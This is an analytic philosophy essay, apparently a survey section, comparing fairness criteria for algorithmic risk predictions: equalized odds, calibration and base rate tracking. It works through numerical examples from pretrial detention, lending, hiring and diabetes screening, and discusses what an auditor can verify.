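The error rates in Hedden's table differ because room A contains clear cases and room B contains borderline ones. Hedden connects this with a problem called infra-marginality. Ian Ayres discussed it in a 2002 paper on police practices, and Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues brought it into the debate about algorithms in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018). On their view, as Hedden describes it, fairness concerns people at the margin. If the police predict who is involved in crime, for example, the weakest evidence on which they flag a black person should be as strong as the weakest evidence on which they flag a white person. Error rates also depend on everyone further from the margin, so two groups can face the same threshold and still have different error rates because one has more people close to it.

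Counting errors by disposition removes this problem when the decision-maker knows everyone's chances, since being close to the threshold then does no harm, but the problem returns when the evidence is imperfect. Suppose the labels are correct in both rooms, but the clerk misreads one in ten, reading a high number as 0.2 lower or a low number as 0.2 higher. In room A, 0.75 becomes 0.55 and 0.125 becomes 0.325, so the predictions stay the same. In room B, 0.6 becomes 0.4 and 0.4 becomes 0.6, so the predictions flip. The revised error rates are therefore zero in room A and 10% in room B, even though the clerk is equally careless in both, applies the same threshold, and would put a person with a 0.4 coin at the same risk in either room.

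Grant's criterion therefore cannot distinguish a group whose evidence is worse from a group with more borderline members, although only the first case looks like evidentiary unfairness.

### Long's case against equal false positive rates

Long writes about decisions, as Grant does, so Long's disagreement with Grant is more direct than Hedden's. Long thinks fair treatment is mainly a matter of the right threshold. Let a be how much worse it is to detain a harmless person than to release them, and b how much worse it is to release a person who will reoffend than to detain them. If a defendant's chance of reoffending is p, detention is better in expectation when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × a, which means when

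p > a/(a + b).

If a is three times b, the threshold is 75%. Long offers this only as the simplest model, since detention also raises questions about rights. More generally, a threshold reflects how seriously a court takes each kind of mistake. If detention does more harm to black defendants, their threshold should perhaps be higher, but the reason would be that harm, not base rates.

This gives Long an argument for calibration. If a score of 8 means a lower risk for black defendants than for white ones, a court that detains everyone with an 8, unaware of this difference, in effect uses a lower risk threshold for black defendants, as if wrongly detaining them mattered less.

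Long's main argument against equal false positive rates uses a class in two sections. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, while section 2 has 10 A papers and 20 B papers. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1, 2 of them wrongly, and 20 Bs in section 2, 4 of them wrongly, so a B is right 80% of the time in both sections. But 10% of the A papers in section 1 get a B, compared with 40% in section 2. Filbert, a section 2 student whose A paper got a B, complains that being in that section made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade.

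Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because a B has a 20% chance of being a mistake in either section. Long argues that if nobody in a group has reason to prefer being in the other group, nobody has a complaint about the inequality, and that without a complaint there is no unfairness. Long also imagines the teacher marking section 1 more harshly, so that 3 of 12 Bs (25%) are wrong. Section 1's false positive rate is then 15%, still well below section 2's 40%, but Long thinks Filbert should now prefer section 2.

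But the 20% is the chance that a paper with a B deserved an A, whereas Filbert wants to know how likely a paper that deserves an A is to get a B. The answer depends on how good the papers that deserved an A in section 2 were, which the example leaves open. If most of them were close to the borderline, Filbert's paper would have fared no better in section 1, and Long is right. If they were as clearly good as those in section 1, the teacher was harder on good papers from section 2, and Filbert has an excellent reason to wish he had been in the other section. So Long's argument shows that unequal false positive rates are not always unfair, which is enough to reject equal rates as a strict requirement, but it doesn't show that unequal rates never matter to fairness.

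Grant writes that Long's further objections can be answered but does not give the answers in the article. The no-preference argument is the most important to answer, because revising the criterion in terms of dispositions does not help with it. A paper deserves its grade before anyone marks it, so Filbert's B is still an error under the revised criterion.

Long also argues that equal rates would require absurd policies. The teacher would have to raise grades in section 2 or lower them in section 1. If officials gave cash to people at high risk of rearrest, equal false positive rates would require a higher risk threshold for black defendants, so some white defendants would get money that black defendants at equal risk would not. Long thinks the criterion seemed attractive in the COMPAS dispute because the group with more false positives was also the disadvantaged one. This argument has less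 force against the revised criterion, since a court that knew everyone's risk could satisfy it with one threshold, although no actual court has that knowledge.

Long also explains why equal rates seem fair. Suppose the organisers of a caving trip know that 50 men and 100 women are short enough to go, but have only 120 places. They should hold a lottery that gives each of them a one-in-five chance of missing out, which makes the rate of exclusion equal for men and women. According to Long, people wrongly carry this judgment over to cases where nobody knows who is qualified. An organiser who cannot tell who is short enough cannot hold such a lottery. Grant can reply that innocent defendants have a claim to equal protection from conviction even though the court cannot identify them. But this reply assumes that fairness can depend on facts beyond anyone's evidence, and Long's argument gives us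 reason to doubt that.

Long accepts that false positive rates have some indirect importance. When a large share of a community's harmless members are in jail, each further mistaken detention may do more damage, which would justify a higher threshold for detaining members of that community.

### Eva's base rate tracking

Benjamin Eva, a philosopher at Duke University, thinks fairness does not require calibration. He defends base rate tracking, the condition that gaps between groups' average scores match the gaps between their base rates. In a case that Hu reproduces, Eva imagines an algorithm that gives drivers with good credit a 5% risk of an accident and drivers with bad credit a 10% risk. For young drivers, the true risk is 3.75% regardless of credit. For old drivers, it is 2.5% with good credit and 5% with bad credit. Calibration fails because a score of 5% corresponds to different risks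 for young and old. But if the four types are equally numerous, young and old have the same average score and the same average risk. Eva thinks the algorithm is fair to both age groups because the errors offset each other. Hu doubts this, because an old driver with good credit gets the same score as a riskier young driver, and the algorithm's excessive leniency toward old drivers with bad credit does little to make up for that.

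Eva argues for the criterion with a lending example. An algorithm predicts default from applicants' zip codes and rates black applicants as much riskier on average than white applicants, although the two groups' actual default rates do not differ by as much.

| | White applicants | Default rate | Black applicants | Default rate | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North | 80 | 10% | 20 | 10% | 10% |
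| South | 20 | 60% | 80 | 22.5% | 30% |
| All | 100 | 20% | 100 | 20% | |

Each score matches the default rate in its zip code. Both groups default at a rate of 20%, but the average score is 14% for white applicants and 26% for black applicants. Eva admits that one could object to using zip codes because past injustice produced their correlation with race, but holds that the predictions are unfair in themselves and that statistics alone should reveal the unfairness.

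Equalized odds can also explain what is wrong here. Suppose each applicant's chance of default equals the rate for their race and zip code, and the bank should lend to anyone whose chance is below 25% but refuses everyone with a score of 30%. All 100 black applicants qualify, but the bank refuses 80 of them, while it refuses none of the 80 white applicants who qualify.

Grant rejects base rate tracking because it can fail when, in Grant's view, nothing is unfair. In the earlier example, the court knows everyone's risk. 60 people in group A and 20 in group B have an 80% chance of reoffending, and the rest have a 10% chance. If the court's tool exaggerates these risks, giving the high-risk people a score of 0.9 and the others 0.05, the average scores are 0.56 for group A and 0.22 for group B. That is a gap of 34 points, while the base rates are 28 points apart. Base rate tracking fails, but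 the court still detains exactly the people it should. Eva could accept that the procedure is fair but insist that the predictions, considered on their own, make group A look worse than it is. Grant anticipates this reply and denies that the predictions are unfair either. The exaggeration is the same for everyone with the same risk, so it looks more like an inaccuracy than an injustice.

### Doubts about calibration itself

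Defenders of calibration usually say it makes a score mean the same thing for everyone. Hu thinks this is false, because each person belongs to many groups. In Hu's example, the eight groups below are the same size and everyone in them has a score of 8.

| | Male | Female |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

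The rate averages 80% within each race and each age, so the score is calibrated by race and by age. But the rate is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily is white, 20 and female. Her score means 80% if we consider her as white, 67.5% if we consider her as a woman and 70% if we consider all three facts, so we cannot tell what her 8 means from calibration by race. Calibrating for more groups reduces the problem, but only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every group, because we can always define a group made up of the people an imperfect predictor gets wrong. And if we knew the right group for each person, we could look up that group's rate and would not need calibration as a safeguard.

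Hedden says that calibration guards against unfairness to people *in virtue of* their group membership. Hu answers that someone who acts on a score alone does not treat Emily as a white person or as a woman, and that no statistic can show which of her groups explains a bad result. This seriously weakens the usual defence of calibration, but a judge who learns that scores run high for black defendants still has a reason to correct them, and Hu allows that calibration may have some other justification. Hu's argument does not support equalized odds, which faces the same difficulty. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, has since discussed fairness to individuals as well as to groups.

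Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* raises a different doubt with a hiring example. 500 men and 500 women apply for a job. Past sexism kept women from gaining experience, so only 20 of the women are qualified, compared with 180 of the men. A committee correctly judges 90% of the qualified and 90% of the unqualified applicants of each sex. It approves 194 men, of whom 162 are qualified (84%), and 66 women, of whom 18 are qualified (27%). Approval is therefore far better evidence of qualification for a man than for a woman. Yet researchers who tested the committee for bias by sending it identical applications under male and female names would find none, and few people would say it was unfair to men.

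Lippert-Rasmussen finds no difference between hiring and sentencing that would make calibration a requirement of fairness in one but not the other. Using an algorithm doesn't make the difference, since an algorithm that reached the same verdicts as the committee would be no less fair. Nor does the fact that courts impose harms while employers offer benefits, because avoiding prison is also a benefit. Lippert-Rasmussen also reverses Long's argument. An unqualified man might complain that approved women are more often unqualified, but his chance of wrongful approval would have been the same 10% if he were a woman, so he has no reason to wish he were one.

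The example satisfies Grant's criterion exactly, but it supports Grant less than it seems to. "Calibration" here means equal predictive values for a yes-or-no verdict, which even calibrated scores need not produce. The committee also both ignores sex and makes mistakes at equal rates, and we may approve of it because it ignores sex. COMPAS ignores race too, and would pass the same test with matched applications. A committee could instead ignore sex but treat career breaks as a sign of low skill, when such breaks are more common among qualified women than qualified men. Identical applications would still get identical answers, but qualified women would be rejected more often than qualified men. Many people would find that unfair, and this case is better evidence for Grant than the original. Lippert-Rasmussen (2024), in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, does not endorse equal error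 rates and suggests that perhaps neither criterion defines fairness.

### Where the two sides disagree

Part of the dispute between Hedden and Grant disappears once we separate predictions from decisions. Hedden thinks that if a fair prediction leads to unjust results, the remedy may be to change something other than the prediction, for example by using different thresholds for different groups. He compares this to a city that introduces a congestion charge and cuts taxes for low earners instead of exempting them from the charge. Grant can agree that reading the labels is a fair way to predict how the coins will land, since Grant's requirement applies to what people do with predictions. The two do disagree when Hedden attaches prizes to the coins, and separating predictions from decisions doesn't remove Grant's disagreement with Long.

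Whether to count errors by outcomes or dispositions depends on what justifies the treatment. *Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice* (2022) makes a related point about standard equalized odds, which relies on the recorded outcome even though something else may morally justify treating people differently. If a court may detain people for being dangerous, danger on the day of the hearing is the right standard, and Grant's correction of ProPublica is sound. But punishment requires guilt, which is not a disposition, so Grant needs another answer to Hedden's argument in cases of punishment.

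The remaining disagreement is about groups. Hedden concedes that races, unlike rooms, have a history of oppression behind them and affect both how people behave and what evidence exists about them. This doesn't weaken Hedden's argument against a criterion meant to hold for any two groups. Grant could restrict equalized odds to groups that matter socially, as Eva does with base rate tracking, and the coins would no longer be a counterexample. But Grant would need a reason for the restriction, and the natural one is that race, unlike a room assigned by lot, helps explain why some qualified people look unqualified. If so, the unfairness lies in why those people look unqualified, and unequal error rates are a sign of it.

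## What choosing equalized odds implies when base rates differ

Groups A and B again have 100 people each, with 60 high-risk people in A and 20 in B. The court cannot see anyone's risk and relies on one imperfect signal, a flag from a questionnaire. The questionnaire flags 80% of high-risk people in both groups, but it also flags 12 of the 40 low-risk people in A (30%) and 4 of the 80 in B (5%). If the court detains everyone with a flag, it violates Grant's criterion. To comply, it can either treat the same flag differently depending on a person's group or find better evidence.

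### Equal error rates from the same evidence

Giving B the error rates of A means wrongly detaining 20 more people in B and halving its positive predictive value. Since the court doesn't know who is low-risk, it has to choose the extra detainees by lot. Let r be the chance that it detains a flagged member of B, and q the chance that it detains an unflagged one. It needs

0.05r + 0.95q = 0.30 for low-risk people, and

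0.80r + 0.20q = 0.80 for high-risk people.

The solution is r = 14/15 and q = 4/15. In B, the court would release about one of the 20 flagged people and detain about 21 of the 80 unflagged people. It would do this only because the questionnaire works badly for A, and nobody in A would be better off.

The court cannot bring A to B's rates instead. It could cut A's false positive rate to 5% by detaining a random one in six of the people flagged there, but it would then detain 13% of A's high-risk members instead of 80%. No other lottery does better, because a high-risk person in A is 2.7 times as likely to be flagged as a low-risk person, compared with 16 times in B, and randomizing cannot raise that ratio. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Hardt, Price and Srebro worked out which error rates one can reach from any given signal, and found that the group with the worst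 predictions limits how well any rule with equal rates can perform.

Sometimes the best rule with equal error rates is worse for both groups than a rule with unequal ones. Suppose that wrongly detaining a low-risk person is three times as bad as wrongly releasing a high-risk one. Detaining everyone with a flag then does 48 units of harm in A and 16 in B. Giving B the error rates of A raises the harm in B to 76. Releasing everyone also equalizes the rates, and does 60 units of harm in A and 20 in B. This is the least harmful rule with equal rates, but it does a quarter more harm in each group than detaining everyone with a flag. Grant could reply that a court with such poor evidence about A should not detain anyone, but the same arithmetic applies to a bank deciding on loans.

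Better evidence can equalize the false positive rates without making anyone worse off. If the court interviews the flagged people in A and correctly clears 10 of the 12 who are low-risk, both groups have a false positive rate of 5%. Hardt and colleagues count this in favor of equalized odds, because a decision-maker who must equalize error rates is harmed by poor evidence and so has a reason to improve it. Better evidence would also reduce what Grant calls evidentiary unfairness. But the remaining flags would be correct 96% of the time in A and 80% of the time in B, so predictive parity would still fail.

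### What equal rates cost in practice

Most real tools give scores rather than flags, and each cut-off produces a pair of error rates. Plotting these pairs for a group gives a curve. If two groups' curves cross at a useful point, the court can choose a cut-off for each group that gives both the same error rates. Otherwise, Hardt and colleagues use two cut-offs for the group with better predictions. The court detains everyone above the higher cut-off, releases everyone below the lower one, and uses a weighted coin toss for those in between. This method doesn't require retraining the tool, but the court has to know each person's group. Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker requirement, equal opportunity, which covers only people who qualify for the benefit. For release before trial, this means equal false positive rates, which the court can achieve with a different cut-off for each group,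 usually without a coin toss.

In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues estimated how much public safety Broward County would lose by requiring equal false positive rates across groups. They proved that the safest rule with equal rates uses a separate risk threshold for each group. If a rule detains some lower-risk members of a group and releases some higher-risk ones, swapping them reduces the number of false positives. The court can then prevent more crime by detaining more high-risk people until the false positive rate returns to its earlier level.

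They took 3,377 black and white defendants from ProPublica's data and trained their own model to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years. They then compared rules that would each detain 30% of defendants, averaging the results over 100 random splits of the data into training and test sets. A single threshold would have detained 31% of the black defendants who were not arrested for a violent crime, and 14% of the white ones. Equalizing these rates would have raised violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 7%, and 14% of detainees would have been people whom the single threshold would have released.

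This is a substantial loss, but the estimate is based on one county's arrest records from the 2010s and one detention rate. The loss under full equalized odds would be at least as large, since it also requires equal false negative rates. The calculation also counts errors by outcomes, and nobody can repeat it for Grant's version with the same data, because the data don't show who was low-risk.

The medical example in *Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) is harder for Grant. Screening for diabetes is worthwhile for people whose risk is above about 1.5%. In American survey data, screening everyone above that level misses 1.7% of white patients with diabetes and less than 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes. Setting the threshold at 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients makes both miss rates 0.7%. But then some white patients get a test that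 does them more harm than good, and some Asian patients miss one that would help them.

Counting errors by disposition doesn't help here, because a patient either already has diabetes or doesn't. If patients qualify for screening by having diabetes, Grant's criterion implies that the single threshold is unfair to white patients, which is hard to believe. Grant could instead say that patients qualify by having a high enough risk given what the doctor can know. But qualification would then depend on the doctor's evidence, and Grant wants fairness to depend on facts beyond that evidence.

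### Calibration and the use of race

Grant says that the revised criterion still normally conflicts with calibration. Suppose again that high-risk people have an 80% chance of reoffending and everyone else has a 10% chance. People with a flag then average 66% in both groups. Among the 40 people in A without one, 12 are high-risk and 28 low-risk, so their average is

(12 × 0.8 + 28 × 0.1)/40 = 31%.

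Among the 80 people in B without a flag, 4 are high-risk and 76 are low-risk, and their average risk is 13.5%. A calibrated tool that uses only the flag and the group must therefore score unflagged people 0.31 in A and 0.135 in B, although their questionnaire results are the same. Using group membership this way does not equalize the error rates, because a court that detains everyone with a score above 0.5 still detains exactly the people with flags.

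Other evidence would not remove the conflict unless it were perfect. If a tool is calibrated, its scores must average 0.52 in A and 0.24 in B, because these are the average chances in the two groups. Let x be the average score of low-risk people and y that of high-risk people, and suppose that both are the same in A and B, as the version of equalized odds for scores requires. Then

0.4x + 0.6y = 0.52 and 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.24,

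which gives x = 0.1 and y = 0.8. A calibrated score is the average chance of the people who receive it, so it cannot be below 0.1. Low-risk people can average 0.1 only if every one of them scores exactly 0.1, which means that the tool has picked out every low-risk person. This is less demanding than predicting everyone's behaviour, but still out of reach.

Grant describes the use of race in such scores as racial profiling and treats it as a drawback of calibration. This profiling arises when race is evidence of risk that the other available information does not capture. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden considers a similar case with unlabeled coins. Everyone knows that the coins in room A have a 10% chance of heads and those in room B a 30% chance, so calibrated scores have to depend on the room. Hedden allows that any choice here may be partly unfair, but would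 rather give up the requirement to ignore group membership than give up calibration.

The diabetes data support Hedden. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found that a model that omitted race underestimated diabetes risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for white patients. Under the 1.5% rule, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a worthwhile test, and about 9% of white patients would get one they were better off without. The issue hardly arises in Broward County. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that adding race did not improve their model, and COMPAS was roughly calibrated without it.

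Grant also cannot object only to calibration for using race, because when the evidence is fixed, equalizing error rates usually means applying different thresholds or lotteries to different groups. An unflagged member of B who is jailed because of the lottery has at least as good a complaint about being treated differently because of their group as an unflagged member of A who gets a higher score. Grant could avoid this problem by insisting on better evidence rather than adjusted decisions, but better evidence would often make race unnecessary for calibrated scores too.

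### What an auditor can find out

The court cannot tell from its records whether it meets Grant's criterion, because nobody can work out each person's chance of reoffending from outcomes, however large the sample. In both groups, 66% of flagged people reoffend. That would be true if the flags covered a mix of high-risk and low-risk people, and also if every flagged person had a 66% chance of reoffending and so counted as high-risk at a threshold of 50%.

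Advocates of calibration have an auditing problem too. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release all white defendants. In both the black and white groups, 20% of defendants will reoffend, and the official detains anyone with a risk above 30%. The official sorts black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores what is known about white defendants and gives them all 20%. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, yet the official detains no white defendants. They conclude that an auditor must inspect the algorithm as well as its results.

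Additional evidence about individuals can also reveal violations of Grant's criterion. Suppose an auditor interviews flagged people in A and identifies a large group of whom only 10% go on to reoffend. If their average chance of reoffending is 10%, at most a fifth of them can have a chance of 50% or more, so the court mislabelled at least four-fifths of them, who were low-risk. If similar interviews in B identify few such people, the auditor has good evidence of a violation. Failing to find a violation would be much weaker evidence that there is none, since the interviews may have missed whatever distinguishes the low-risk people. The auditor also needs to know what flagged people do when free, which no one can observe if the court detains them. A regulator could therefore sometimes show that a court violates the revised criterion, but could hardly certify that one meets it.

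### Ways to soften the conflict

Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, keep equalized odds and weaken calibration to a condition they call Spanning, which requires each group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores the tool gives the group's members. A tool violates Spanning if, for example, it gives everyone in a group a score above 0.25 when only 25% of them are positive. Their simplest example has two groups of three people, with one positive in the first group and two in the second. The tool gives each positive person 2/3 and each negative person 1/3. This satisfies both Spanning and equalized odds, although the base rates differ and the predictions are imperfect.

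Spanning leaves out most of what people want from calibration. If the only scores are 0 and 1, any group with both scores satisfies it. Spanning therefore permits the lottery that brings B to A's error rates, even though detention is then half as good a sign of high risk in B as in A. Nielsen and Stewart admit that the condition is weak and easy to meet on its own, but they reply that nobody can guarantee both Spanning and equalized odds without knowing who is positive. That is true of the actual numbers of errors, but Grant's criterion concerns the chances of error. A court that tossed a fair coin for every defendant would meet his criterion, because everyone would have the same 50% chance of detention, and in groups of 100 it would almost certainly meet Spanning too. The two conditions are therefore compatible, but a court can meet both while ignoring all its evidence.

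Eva's base rate tracking keeps more of calibration, but Stewart and colleagues proved that it conflicts with equalized odds. If two groups share a false positive rate f and a false negative rate m, a group with base rate p has an average label of f + p(1 − f − m), so the gap between the groups' average labels is the gap between their base rates multiplied by 1 − f − m. Base rate tracking requires the two gaps to be equal. Both criteria can therefore hold only if the base rates are the same or there are no errors. If the court had A's error rates in both groups, it would detain 60% of A and 40% of B, a gap of 20 points when the base rates differ by 40.

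Stewart and colleagues also state, without giving the proof, that a version of base rate tracking with ratios instead of differences fails in the same way. Their claim is slightly too strong. Suppose a tool never flags a low-risk person and misses 20% of high-risk people in each group. Its average label in each group is then 80% of the base rate, so it satisfies both the ratio version and equalized odds. But few courts can expect to avoid false positives entirely.

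The philosopher Fabian Beigang also proposes modifying both equalized odds and predictive parity so that they apply to matched members of the groups. Fleisher agrees that the modified criteria are more compatible but objects that the matching relies on idealized assumptions that often fail in practice. Matching can reduce the conflict because the impossibility theorems depend on unequal base rates, but it would not by itself help the low-risk people in A. If we compare 20 high-risk and 40 low-risk people from each group, the base rates are equal, but the questionnaire still flags 30% of the low-risk people from A and 5% of those from B.

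Fleisher's view that every criterion is only evidence of fairness removes the contradiction. One of his cases counts against calibration. A city gives every house the maximum score for lead paint, because missing a poisoned child would be terrible and treating a house is cheap. Black homeowners are more likely to have lead paint, so the score corresponds to different risks for black and white owners, but nobody has been treated unfairly. Grant can welcome this case, since the error rates are equal. He could also accept that calibration is evidence of fairness while keeping revised equalized odds as a requirement. But a court that accepts Fleisher's view still has to decide whether to detain 20 more low-risk people in B, and it can't determine whether detaining them would make things fairer just from knowing that unequal error rates are evidence of unfairness.

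*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* measures the trade-off with an identity that applies to scores calibrated for the population as a whole, though perhaps not within each group. The identity adds up the differences between groups in calibration and in average scores, with average scores compared separately among positives and among negatives. Each difference is weighted by how many people it concerns and how mixed the groups are among them. The total always equals the tool's mean squared error multiplied by the difference between one group's share of the positives and its share of the negatives. Group A supplies 75% of the high-risk people and 33% of the low-risk ones, a difference of 0.417. The table applies the identity to the court's options, using as each label's score the share of high-risk people among everyone who receives it.

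| | Detain everyone flagged | Give B the rates of A | Interview flagged people in A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False positive rate, A and B | 30%, 5% | 30%, 30% | 5%, 5% |
| Positive predictive value, A and B | 80%, 80% | 80%, 40% | 96%, 80% |
| Mean squared error | 0.133 | 0.182 | 0.098 |
| Total from the identity | 0.056 | 0.076 | 0.041 |
| of which unequal error rates | 0.022 | 0 | 0 |
| of which miscalibration | 0.033 | 0.076 | 0.041 |

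The lottery in B removes the difference in error rates but more than doubles the miscalibration. In the same paper's experiments with COMPAS data, methods that reduced one kind of disparity similarly tended to increase another and raise the total. The paper calls this total an unfairness budget, but defenders of calibration and defenders of equalized odds would each deny that all of it is unfair. Differences in opposite directions can also cancel out, so a small total may hide large disparities. The last column is the most useful for Grant because it shows better evidence equalizing the error rates and lowering the total. Better evidence leaves slightly more miscalibration than the original flags did, but far less than the lottery.
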